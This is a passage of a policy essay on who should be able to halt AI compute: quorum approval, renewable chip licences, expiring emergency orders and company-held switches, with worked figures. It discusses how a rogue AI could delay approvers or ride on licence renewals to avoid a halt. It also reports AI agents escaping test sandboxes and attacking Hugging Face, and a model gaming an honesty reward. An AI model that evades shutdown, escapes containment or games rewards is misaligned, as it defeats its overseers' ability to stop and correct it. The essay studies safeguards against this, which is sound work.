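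Counting signatures is the better understood part of requiring several approvals. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues judged it possible to build chips that need regular approval signed by the right parties, though they wanted more analysis of unusual cases. Nobody seems to have worked out in detail how to organise the approvers, including what evidence they would see and what would happen if two of them didn't answer at three in the morning. Those details would determine how often requiring a quorum delayed a halt.

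### Five approvers instead of one

People often assume that a quorum must be slower than a single official. Whether it is depends on how many spare members it has, which a simple example can show. The figures are only for illustration. Suppose each approver has an 80% chance of being reachable in time, and approves any justified halt once reached. Suppose also that each would wrongly approve a halt in 5% of false alarms, and that all of them act independently. If p is the chance that one approver says yes, then

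chance of at least m approvals = the sum, from k = m to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. For a justified halt under a 3-of-5 rule, p is 0.8. There is a 20.5% chance that exactly three approvers are reachable, 41.0% for exactly four and 32.8% for all five, which makes 94.2% after rounding. For a false alarm, p is 0.05 and the same sum gives about 0.12%.

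For the waiting time, suppose that everyone receives the request at once and that response times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 20 minutes. This means that someone who has not answered yet is as likely to answer in the next minute as in any earlier one. With five people considering the request, the first approval takes 20/5 = 4 minutes on average. The second takes another 20/4 = 5 minutes and the third another 20/3, or nearly 7. In general,

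average wait = 20 × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − m + 1)) minutes.

| Rule | Justified halt approved in time | False alarm leads to a halt | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 80% | 5% | 20 minutes |
| 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 0.7% | 17 minutes |
| 3 of 3 | 51.2% | 0.01% | 37 minutes |
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 22.6% | 4 minutes |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 2.3% | 9 minutes |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.12% | 16 minutes |
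| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.00003% | 46 minutes |

On these assumptions, a 3-of-5 quorum makes fewer errors of both kinds than the single official and is slightly faster. A 2-of-3 quorum also makes fewer errors of both kinds, and is roughly what the American bill would create if it gave votes to the two officials whom the secretary has to consult. The 3-of-3 and 3-of-5 rules both need three signatures, but the two spare members raise the chance of a timely halt from 51% to 94% and cut the wait by more than half. Requiring everyone to sign nearly eliminates wrongful halts, but with five approvers it misses two-thirds of the justified ones. Letting any one of five act alone is the fastest option but produces the most wrongful halts, since only one person has to believe a false alarm.

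The quorum's advantage disappears when time is very short. With an average response of 20 minutes, 80% of approvers answer within about 32 minutes, so "in time" in the table means within roughly half an hour. If the deadline is five minutes, a single official meets it 22% of the time and a 3-of-5 quorum less than 8%. The two are equally likely to meet a deadline of about 14 minutes, when a typical approver is 50% likely to have answered, and the quorum does better with longer deadlines.

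Faster approvers move that crossing point. If all five had duty officers who answered in two minutes on average, the quorum would be more reliable for any deadline longer than about 83 seconds. Adding duty officers might do more to prevent late halts than requiring fewer signatures. But an officer who has two minutes to decide may make more mistakes, which the 5% error rate in the example doesn't account for.

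### When approvers fail together

The example depends heavily on the approvers being independent, and in a real emergency they often would not be. They might all be looking at the same forged log. Suppose the evidence in 2% of false alarms fools every approver, and each approver errs independently in enough of the other false alarms to keep their individual error rate at 5%. A 3-of-5 quorum would then approve a wrongful halt in about 2% of false alarms, about 17 times as often as if all their errors were independent. Adding approvers cannot bring this rate below 2% while they all rely on the same log.

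Giving each approver separate evidence would help more than adding approvers. One could read the developer's logs, another examine the data centre's network traffic, and a third talk to the organisations under attack. Gathering this evidence takes time unless the approvers have arranged access beforehand.

Approvers can also lose contact together. If a common outage cuts off all five 10% of the time, and each is reachable 80% of the time overall, the 3-of-5 quorum succeeds in 89% of cases. That is better than the 80% for one official, but adding members cannot raise it above 90%. These figures assume accidental outages, whereas an attacker would choose the moment, and Colgan and colleagues expect a capable adversary to try to cause several failures at once. If all five approvers use the same telephone network or messaging service, one successful attack could leave the quorum unable to act.

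Finally, approvers may wait for each other. If three of them review the evidence one after another, the average wait rises from 16 minutes to an hour. Each may also be reluctant to sign first, particularly if the order would stop an ally's data centres. Once two respected colleagues have signed, however, the third may assume that they have checked the evidence and sign without reading it. If only one member of a quorum checks the evidence properly, the quorum has the same error rate as a single official and takes longer.

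Some members may refuse for reasons of their own. If two of the five governments oppose any halt that affects their companies, the other three must all be reachable, and the chance of success falls to 51%. In an m-of-n quorum, m members can force a halt and n − m + 1 can block one. In a 3-of-5 quorum both numbers are three, so an attacker has to capture three members either to prevent a justified halt or to cause a wrongful one. In a 5-of-5 quorum, an attacker needs all five members to cause a halt but only one to prevent it.

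### Renewing permission instead of ordering a halt

Several parties can also give their approval to keep the chips running, by renewing the chips' time-limited licences. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes three parts of such a system: the licence, a meter that records how much the chip has been used, and the action that follows when the licence runs out. The meter might count clock cycles or measure energy.

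*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls a renewable licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block an order to stop, but blocking a renewal would only make the chip stop sooner. A signed halt order therefore works where the owner does not interfere with the connection, while a renewable licence also works against an owner who wants to keep the chips running.

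Petrie and colleagues mention three possible rules for renewing a licence, which require a signature from any one government in a group, from a majority, or from all of them. If m of n parties must sign a renewal, then n − m + 1 refusals cause a halt. *International Security Applications* favours letting any one major state renew as a protection against abuse, because all of them would then have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped. Requiring every state to sign prevents anyone from running chips without international agreement, but it also lets any single state stop everyone else's chips.

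For the same reason, a licence that any one state can renew is a weak tool in an emergency. The state hosting the dangerous system could keep renewing its licences even if the others refused. A majority rule avoids both extremes.

If an approver doesn't respond, the effect is the same as a refusal. The last column of this table is based on the assumptions that licences last a day, that each approver's signing service fails on 1% of days, independently of the others, and that the chips get only one attempt at renewal.

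| Signatures required to renew | Refusals that cause a halt | Halts that nobody intended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | Practically none |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | About one in 280 years |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | About 18 a year |

Computers would have to do the routine signing, because there would be too many licences for officials to review individually. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand security circuits each, and two licences per circuit per day. That is two billion licences a day, or six billion signatures if three approvers signed each licence separately. Officials would decide which chips the signing service should leave out, and a chip would stop once enough approvers had put it on their exclusion lists. An attacker who could secretly edit enough of those lists could wrongfully stop chips without stealing any keys, so the lists need the same protection as the keys.

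The basic design in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* uses different quorums for changing the rules and for keeping the chips running. All approvers must sign any new set of rules, which then lasts for a limited time, such as three months. If they can't agree on a replacement, a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend the existing rules, so one state can't hold the system hostage by refusing to sign. Requiring unanimity still makes new restrictions slow to introduce, and it in effect lets the most risk-tolerant member decide how much risk everyone accepts. Adding approvers makes abuse harder but worsens both problems.

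### How long a licence should last

A decision to stop renewing licences takes effect after half the licence period on average (12 hours for a daily licence) and after the whole period at most. If daily licences expire at evenly spread times, a quarter of the chips stop within six hours of the decision and the last ones after a full day. If they all expire at midnight, the chips stop together, but the wait depends on when the approvers decide. A three-month licence would delay a halt by about six weeks on average.

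How much a 12-hour delay matters depends on the target. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes licensing in its plan for a "Compute Pause Button", which is meant to prevent training runs above a set size. Such runs take weeks or months, so losing 12 hours matters little. But 12 hours could be far too long against an agent that is already breaking into hospitals.

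The real delay may also be longer than the licence period. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a licensing scheme that would run in firmware, ideally added by updating chips already sold. It suggests storing several licences on each chip to avoid needless interruptions. A chip with seven unused daily licences could run for another week after the approvers had refused to issue more. Petrie and colleagues note in their 2024 report that if the meter counts cycles, an operator could secretly leave chips idle and save up the allowance. They suggest requiring usage reports, but somebody would have to check the reports for this to help.

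Shorter licences reduce the delay before a shutdown but leave less time to repair a broken connection, so Petrie wants them to last for days. A one-hour licence stops a dangerous system after 30 minutes on average, but if the connection to the approvers fails, it stops healthy chips just as quickly, and all of them within the hour. Spare approvers do not help if all their signatures arrive through the link that failed.

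Backup delivery routes, such as the satellite links that Petrie suggests, would lower this risk. Frequent renewals would be a burden for sites that keep their chips isolated for security, so Petrie and colleagues propose data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. New licences could then enter automatically without information leaking out by the same path. Someone would still have to install and test these connections at every site before an emergency.

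A chip could also fall back to limited operation instead of stopping completely. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip without a valid licence could still work in a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, or run particular models that authorities had approved as safe. This would reduce the harm from both communications failures and wrongful halts. But these exceptions would be permanent, so mistakes in them would be hard to correct, and the dangers of an approved model may be discovered only long after its release. Petrie and colleagues even imagine that most chips for running finished models might be designed to operate without a licence. If an agent built on one of the approved models then got out of control, refusing to renew licences would not stop it.

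## A short halt that lapses unless others confirm it

A single official can order a halt within minutes, but may leave it in force long after the alarm has proved false. A quorum catches more mistakes but does worse when only a few minutes are available. As a compromise, one person, the emergency holder, can order a short halt alone. The order expires automatically unless a quorum confirms it. Afterward, a body that did not order the halt reviews whether it was justified.

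Several constitutions use versions of this arrangement for national emergencies, and some 2026 proposals for controlling AI models come close to it. Nobody seems to have published a complete version for AI chips. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that it remains dangerously unclear who would use the kill switches that lawmakers want, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. A complete version would have to settle these questions and how long each person's decision lasts.

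### Who acts, and for how long

The table shows one way to fill in the details. The periods are only illustrative.

| Part | Who | What triggers it | How long it lasts | How a chip could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency halt | The emergency holder, for example the duty officer of a national AI security agency | Reasonable grounds to believe that a named system is causing grave harm or is about to | Six hours at most | It accepts the holder's signature only on orders of six hours or less |
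| Confirmation | Three of five approvers, not including the holder | The emergency order, which goes to all five at once | Three days for each confirmation | It accepts a later end time only with three valid signatures |
| Automatic expiry | Nobody | The end time passes without confirmation | Until someone issues a new order | It resumes work by itself |
| After-the-fact review | A court or inspectorate that took no part in the decision | Every emergency order, including those that lapse | Findings within 30 days | It keeps the signed order as a record |

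The holder's power has to be narrow because nobody checks its use in advance. An order should name the systems it covers and use the mildest measure likely to contain the danger. The holder should not be able to install firmware, replace approvers or extend the order, since any of these would let one person get around the time limit.

A short halt can have a looser trigger than an open-ended power, because a mistake should last only hours. The AI Kill Switch Act requires that an incident has already occurred. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a present or impending danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. This definition would suit an earlier trigger because an official using it could act before the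 damage happened, although its thresholds are higher than the ten deaths or $100 million in the Kill Switch Act.

The approvers need the power to end a halt early as well as to extend it. Otherwise a false alarm that they recognized within 20 minutes would still stop the chips for six hours. The review should cover lapsed orders as well as confirmed ones, because an official who wanted to embarrass a company could otherwise order a six-hour halt, never seek confirmation, and avoid review.

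### An order with an end time

A chip could check signatures in the same way as for a quorum's order, and enforce the time limits in these steps:

1. The holder signs an order that states how long the halt should last. The chip rejects any order longer than six hours.
2. The chip slows down or stops its main work and begins counting clock cycles.
3. If an extension arrives with three approvers' signatures, the chip replaces the count with the longer period. If a release arrives with three signatures, it resumes at once.
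4. When the count runs out, the chip resumes without needing any further message.

At 1.4 billion cycles a second, six hours is about 30 trillion cycles, which a 45-bit counter can hold. By counting cycles, the chip avoids relying on an outside clock, which its owner could set forward. But the chip must keep the count when it loses power, or the owner could cancel a halt by switching the chip off and on again. The small part that counts cycles and receives messages also has to keep running while the rest of the chip is stopped.

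No such chip exists, so for now the end time would be written into the order, and the operator would restart its systems then. This protects users nearly as well, because operators usually want to restart. The chip would mainly help against a holder who claimed that an expired order was still in force.

### Majorities that rise with time

The idea that emergency powers should become harder to extend comes from constitutional law. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, was responding to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the detention of terrorism suspects without the usual evidence. He accepted that a government may have to act at once after an attack, but feared that politicians would use the panic to impose lasting restrictions. His "supermajoritarian escalator" would work like this:

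| Period | Approval required |
|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks at most if the legislature is not sitting | Executive alone |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority of the legislature |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every further two months | 80% |

The required majority stops rising at 80%, so an emergency could in principle last for years if that share of legislators kept voting for it. Ackerman thought this unrealistic unless terrorists struck repeatedly with devastating effect.

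Under a simple majority rule, a governing party could keep extending the emergency with its own votes. The rising threshold lets smaller and smaller minorities block an extension. Ackerman also expected it to help legislators who were afraid to look weak just after an attack, because they could vote for the emergency once or twice and then oppose extending it again. An executive that would soon need its opponents' votes would have a reason to use its powers mildly from the start.

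Approvers can't check much if the holder of the emergency power controls the evidence, and Ackerman worried that his escalator would tempt governments to hide embarrassing facts. He therefore wanted the opposition to hold most seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The executive would have to give these committees complete and immediate access to its documents, and the committees would report to the legislature before each vote. After the emergency, an inquiry with an opposition chair and majority would publish a report within a year. For an AI halt, the equivalent would be letting approvers get logs directly from the operator, without going through the holder of the emergency power.

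South Africa's constitution has a simpler system of rising thresholds. Ackerman explains that a simple majority can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and extend it once by up to three months. Each later extension needs a 60% majority. He notes that a party that regularly wins large majorities might still extend an emergency almost indefinitely. A 3-of-5 quorum would have the same weakness if three of its members were close allies.

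Ackerman allows a week of unilateral power because a legislature needs time to convene and consider the matter. Five approvers who are already on call need much less time, so the equivalent period for a halt is probably a few hours. His trigger, an actual attack, fits AI less well. He required one because he thought emergency powers were meant to reassure a frightened public, whereas a halt is meant to stop harm, preferably before it happens.

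The rising majority is also a doubtful fit. Suppose a system is dangerous, and each of five approvers independently has a 90% chance of voting to keep it stopped. The halt continues 99% of the time if three votes are required, 92% if four are required and only 59% if all five are required. Ackerman could accept this risk because he expected the need for reassurance to decline over time. But a model that can break into hospitals is just as capable two months later unless somebody has changed it or improved its safeguards. A rising majority therefore makes most sense if it pushes officials to replace the emergency halt with an ordinary measure, such as a court order, before the threshold gets too high.

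### Checking the claim before or after the order

In 2026 the United States government took two AI models out of use without any of these safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, and the company withdrew both worldwide. Fable 5 was available to the public again after 18 days. The order restricted access to the models, and nobody disabled any chips.

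Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government had no trusted way to test the security claim behind the order and no remedy in proportion to it. He wants Congress to create an AI security agency with an emergency procedure for credible, acute threats:

1. The agency spends up to 72 hours reviewing the claim.
2. It then issues a temporary order with a proportionate remedy.
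3. Independent evaluators check the finding.
4. The agency gives a written determination within 30 days.
5. If a deadline passes unmet, the order lapses.

The last rule puts the burden on the government, which loses the restriction if it does not finish its work. Courts could also review the result. But Rasser's 72-hour review comes before the order, so a dangerous system could keep running for three days while the agency investigated. He defends the period as triage, in which the agency would check one specific claim against results it already held from a standard 30-day review before the model's release. Three days might be quick enough for a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, which reportedly prompted the June order, but it is far too slow for an agent already inside hospital networks.

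It would also need a better-equipped agency than the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Rasser proposes to build on. The centre has done more than 40 evaluations, but it has only about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024.

If the 30 days run from the date of the order, a mistaken restriction could last longer than the June shutdown did. But it would probably do less harm, because Rasser's remedies are graduated. A narrow flaw might require only a patch and monitoring, and a moderate increase in the potential for misuse might lead to narrower access and more logging. Temporary restrictions would apply to dangerous capabilities whose safeguards users could bypass.

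Officials in California prefer to act first and check afterwards. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a state report of 16 November that proposes letting officials stop a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and rescind the order once the imminent danger passed, and the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate every case. This resembles the compromise, except that the order does not seem to have an expiry date, so it would last until officials decided the danger was over or the developer persuaded a judge to suspend it. Under automatic expiry, the people who want the halt to continue have to persuade others.

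According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, California's power would apply when a company refused to contain its own system. Letting the company act first could prevent unnecessary orders, but officials would need a short deadline for deciding that it had refused. The same report recommends cutting the time for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, which might save more time than any change to the approval rules. None of this is law, and CalMatters reported that legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December.

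Britain's rejected clause NC12 already provided for a debate in each House. With only a small change, it could have ended the shutdown unless both Houses then voted to continue it.

### When acting first pays

An automatic end date also changes how strong the evidence must be to justify acting without approval. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose approvals take two hours and the approvers always decide correctly. If the alarm is true, each hour of delay costs $50 million, net of what a halt would cost the system's ordinary users. If it is false, a halt costs $10 million an hour until it ends, while waiting for the approvers costs nothing because they would reject the halt.

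Acting first on a true alarm saves two hours of delay, or $100 million. Acting first on a false alarm costs $240 million if the halt lasts 24 hours. If p is the probability that the alarm is true, acting first pays when

p × 100 > (1 − p) × 240, or p > 240 / 340, which is about 71%.

If a wrongful halt lasts only six hours, it costs $60 million, and the threshold falls to 60/160, or 37.5%. In general,

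p > (w × T) / (w × T + d × A),

where w is the hourly cost of a wrongful halt, T is how long it lasts, d is the net hourly cost of delay and A is the time that approvals take.

| A wrongful halt ends after | Cost of a wrongful halt | Acting first pays if the alarm is more likely to be true than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $20 million | 17% |
| 6 hours | $60 million | 37.5% |
| 24 hours | $240 million | 71% |
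| 72 hours | $720 million | 88% |
| 18 days, the length of the June shutdown | $4.3 billion | 98% |
| 30 days | $7.2 billion | 99% |

If a halt expires quickly, an official can justify ordering it sooner and on weaker evidence. If a mistaken halt is likely to last a month, an official should be almost certain before acting alone. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for a halt, so a careful secretary would have good reason to hesitate, which defeats part of the purpose of giving the power to one person.

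The two-hour row applies if the approvers release the chips as soon as they reject the alarm. T then equals A, so the time cancels out of the formula and the threshold becomes w / (w + d), or one in six, however long approvals take. Giving approvers the power to release the chips may therefore matter more than the exact length of the emergency order. The expiry date is still needed in case the approvers do not answer.

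A narrower order also lowers the threshold. If the holder can contain the danger by suspending one customer, and a mistake would cost $1 million an hour instead of $10 million, the threshold for a 24-hour halt drops from 71% to 19%. Throttling lowers the threshold only if it slows the dangerous work more than the ordinary work. If it removes 80% of the harm from a wrongful halt but also 80% of the benefit from a justified one, the threshold stays the same.

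The emergency holder's power to act first is less valuable when the quorum is quick. If the quorum approves a halt within 20 minutes, acting first saves only about $17 million on a true alarm, and the threshold for a six-hour halt rises to 78%. An agency that can keep several approvers on duty might need an emergency holder only for alarms that leave just a few minutes to act.

Like the simpler rule for a single office, the calculation is only as good as the official's estimate of p.

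### What silence does

The people who have to decide may be asleep, out of contact or unable to agree. The shutdown arrangement determines what happens to the chips in that case.

| Arrangement | Whose silence | What happens | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum before a halt | Approvers | AI compute keeps running | Late halt |
| Emergency order with automatic expiry | Approvers | AI compute stops, then restarts | Late halt, after a few hours of protection |
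| Renewable licence | The services that sign renewals | AI compute stops | A stoppage that nobody ordered |
| Order under the AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary, after the company asks for reconsideration | The halt continues | A wrongful halt that nobody ends |

Under Germany's constitution, a "state of defence", the most serious kind of emergency, continues until both houses of parliament vote to end it. The Kill Switch Act has a similar default. Ackerman criticizes the German rule because inaction can prolong the emergency indefinitely.

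Chips restart when an emergency order expires but stop when a renewable licence expires, so different attackers would want to block the signers. A rogue AI system under an emergency order benefits if it can keep three approvers from answering for six hours, perhaps by disrupting their phones. If the chips instead depend on licences, the same system benefits when the renewals continue. Someone who wanted to shut down other people's AI services, such as a hostile state or a blackmailer, would then have a reason to keep the signers from renewing.

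If every official did nothing, the automated signing services would still renew licences, including those of a dangerous system that nobody had put on an exclusion list, so silence from officials differs somewhat from silence from the services themselves. An emergency order at least starts with one person who has noticed the danger.

Whether a halt should lapse by default depends on what the chips are doing. If hospitals or banks rely on them, a long unintended stoppage could do great damage, which favours letting the halt lapse. A training run for a new and poorly understood model can usually wait a few more days, so it may be safer to keep those chips stopped until someone approves a restart.

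### Restarting a dangerous system

If a halt expires automatically, a harmful system can restart because the approvers were slow. The earlier calculation assumed that approvals always take two hours. If they instead average two hours and follow the same exponential distribution as the response times in the earlier quorum example, about 5% will take longer than six hours. A six-hour limit would then let about one dangerous system in 20 restart.

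On average, the approvers would need another two hours to stop it again, which would cost $100 million, or $5 million when averaged over all true alarms. A 24-hour limit would almost eliminate these restarts, but it would add $180 million to the cost of any false alarm whose halt lasted the full 24 hours. On these figures, a six-hour limit is better unless more than 97% of alarms are true.

The answer changes if a restart could cause irreversible harm. Suppose the agent would use its first minutes to copy itself to machines beyond anyone's reach and cause $10 billion in damage. The 5% chance of a restart then costs an average of $500 million per true alarm, and the 24-hour limit is better if just over a quarter of alarms are true. An intelligent adversary would also try to delay the approvers, so the risk of a restart could be well above 5%.

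After a halt expires, operators may restart the system but don't have to. A responsible operator that still saw signs of danger would leave it off. This answers much of the objection for companies that cooperate, but none of it for an operator that is reckless or has lost control of its own computers. For those operators, chips could run at reduced speed for the first few hours after expiry, giving late approvers some extra time.

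Another option is to require more signatures as the halt gets longer. The holder could act alone for six hours, one approver could extend the halt to a full day, and anything longer would need three. This is Ackerman's escalator on a much shorter timescale. It makes an accidental restart unlikely, because only one of the five approvers has to answer in the first six hours. But a holder who wants to abuse the power needs only one ally to extend the halt to a full day.

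A fixed maximum that could not be extended would be riskier. Poland's president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days and extend it once by 60 days with parliament's approval, but then it must end even if the crisis continues. Ackerman thinks that ending emergency powers during a continuing crisis invites officials to break the law. They would face the same temptation if a halt had to end while an agent was still attacking hospitals.

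### Repeated orders and early damage

An expiry date achieves little if the holder can sign a new order whenever the old one ends. Four six-hour orders in a row make a 24-hour halt, which raises the evidence needed to justify acting before others confirm from 37.5% back to 71%. The law could forbid a second order on the same evidence without the quorum's consent, but a determined holder could get around this by citing a new log entry or choosing a slightly different target.

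A chip could apply a cruder rule that leaves less room for dispute, such as accepting no more than six hours of emergency halts from the holder in any 30 days, whatever the stated reason. But an adversary could then provoke a false alarm, wait for the holder to use up the allowance and begin the real attack the next day. Each chip would also count only its own halts, so the holder could still halt one of a company's data centres after another.

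Ackerman would make a new emergency harder to declare for a while without ruling it out. If extending the old emergency would have required an 80% vote, declaring a new one also requires 80% at first, and the threshold drops a step every two months. For AI compute, a second emergency order against the same company within a month might need one approver's signature, and a third might need two. The holder could still respond to a real attack that followed a false alarm, although reaching even one approver would take time.

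The last objection is that a halt may do lasting damage before it expires. Suppose stopping the chips on a false alarm causes an immediate loss of $100 million, on top of the $10 million an hour. With a six-hour limit, acting first then requires a 62% chance that the alarm is true. With a 24-hour limit, it requires a 77% chance. Shortening the halt still lowers the required chance, but only by about half as much as before.

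Limiting what the holder can stop is more useful when the damage comes early. An order could exempt chips that serve hospitals, unless the danger came from those chips, or give users a few minutes to switch to a backup. Both Ackerman's scheme and NC12 provide for compensation in some form, which would help a company that lost money much more than a patient whose treatment had gone wrong.

A short halt can also fully achieve an improper purpose before it lapses. Stopping a company's systems for six hours on the day of a major product launch might ruin the launch, and the approvers could only shorten the interruption. Expiry offers almost no protection against such abuse, so any deterrent would have to come from the later review and the consequences for a holder found at fault.

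## Leaving the switch with the companies

The power to stop AI machines could stay with the company that operates them instead of going to a single official, a quorum or an emergency holder outside it. Nobody outside the company could then order a halt, and chipmakers would not build remote switches into their products. A law might still require companies to be able to shut down their own systems.

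### What the operator knows and can do

The operator runs the monitors, keeps the logs and employs the engineers who understand them, so it will usually see an alarm before any official does. It can also check an AI agent's actions before they reach the outside world, faster than any outside approver could. After its Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic built an automatic detector for attempts to escape a test environment. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the detector blocks the suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

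An operator also knows what else is running on its machines. When OpenAI stopped risky research jobs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it checked each job separately before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that safety research had priority in moving to more secure systems. An official with a list of chips to switch off could not have distinguished between jobs in this way. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 applied only to foreign users, but it resulted in Anthropic withdrawing two models from everyone.

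An operator can sometimes fix a problem without a long shutdown. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and continued from an earlier copy. An outsider would probably have missed these signs, and a switch alone would only have let them stop the run.

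Acting without outside approval saves time, but perhaps less than supporters imagine. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the process takes about an hour. The 3-of-5 quorum in the earlier example took 16 minutes on average, which would lengthen the process by roughly a quarter.

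A company also has little reason to abuse a switch that stops only its own systems, since it would lose revenue. A mistaken stop can also do little harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about the release of its Astra model, warns that monitoring will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A ChatGPT user may then only have to review the agent's next action before it continues.

### Nvidia's objection to built-in switches

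Nvidia opposes any remote switch in its chips. In the company's public statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber calls such a switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". He argues that good security uses several layers of protection so that no single weakness can bring down a system, and that a kill switch would create such a weakness. Nvidia's processors run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as AI models, so a hacker who found a way to trigger the switch could do damage far beyond the AI industry.

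His main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the U.S. National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted people's communications but let the government decrypt them with keys held in reserve. Researchers found flaws that would have let others tamper with the system, and users trusted it less because the government had access.

The comparison is imperfect, since someone who misused Clipper's access could have listened in secret, whereas the owner of a chip would soon notice that it had stopped. A quorum also removes a single point of failure, because a thief would need several keys. But the circuit that checks those keys could have a flaw, and an attacker who found it might not need any keys. Reber's point about permanence is serious because engineers can often repair flawed software but could not easily repair a design like Petrie's, which fixes the checking circuit and its public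 keys in silicon.

Reber's list of medical scanners and traffic systems matters less if a rule covers only the chips in large AI data centres. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since foreign customers may not want chips that the US government can turn off. Reber himself warns that switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology".

He does not object to optional software that users control, which is close to what supporters of company control want. But users can turn this software off, and so could an AI system that had taken over their accounts.

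### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a company-held switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* describes the switch as a way for companies to slow or halt their own AI agents. The developer would decide when to use it, and the government could not order a halt.

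On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anews, Paul feared that the open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused, saying another study could delay action further.

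One senator's objection shows little about how the whole Senate would have voted, but the bill's prospects were already poor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported the day before that none of three AI bills in Congress had a timetable for a vote. Kennedy thought his bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. The Senate does not appear to have taken it up again, and like Lieu's bill it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats then take over the Senate. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* lists safety standards and more monitoring among their likely priorities but does not mention reviving Kennedy's idea.

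A fairly simple answer to Paul's worry about breadth is to exempt smaller systems, as the AI Kill Switch Act does with its thresholds for revenue and computing cost. The two bills otherwise start from the same gap in the law. A statement from the Office of Rep. Lieu points out that no law guarantees that AI companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Kennedy's bill would require companies to have that ability but would not require them to use it.

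### Objections to government orders

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, opposes giving the government that second power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls it "very unlikely" that officials could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyberattack, and thinks they are much more likely to misuse it. He also sees a threat to the First Amendment, because AI systems handle information and speech. The article describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies, which its supporters abandoned partly because people feared that government control would endanger speech and create a single point of failure.

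Two of Thierer's other objections also apply to Kennedy's approach. He fears that companies would do only the legal minimum, which is a risk with any mandatory switch, whoever presses it. He also notes that American law does not govern Chinese systems, which would be equally true of a law that left the decision to American companies. His case for keeping officials away from the switch therefore rests mainly on their slowness and the danger of abuse.

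### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

The best evidence for trusting the companies is that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work between July and September 2026. Much of it was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The table is based on the companies' own accounts.

| Company | What it stopped | How soon | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
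| OpenAI | Research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | "Immediately" after the Hugging Face incident | A restricted route reopened "fairly quickly"; other work resumed case by case |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After the same incident; no exact date given | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | No exact date given | Until 28 August |
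| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Apparently on the day a model gained internet access, 20 September | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Outside and internal cyber evaluations of unreleased models | After it found break-ins during tests; no exact date given | Briefly for internal tests; outside ones had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | No exact date given | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |

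The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training on 1 October, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's internet access to 2 September, 18 days before the pause. This is probably a misprint for 20 September, the date in other press reports.

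These were real interruptions, and OpenAI used the September one to attack its own defences. Its test agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet, and the company then fixed the flaws they had exploited. But the companies seem to have taken much longer to realise they had a problem than to act once they knew.

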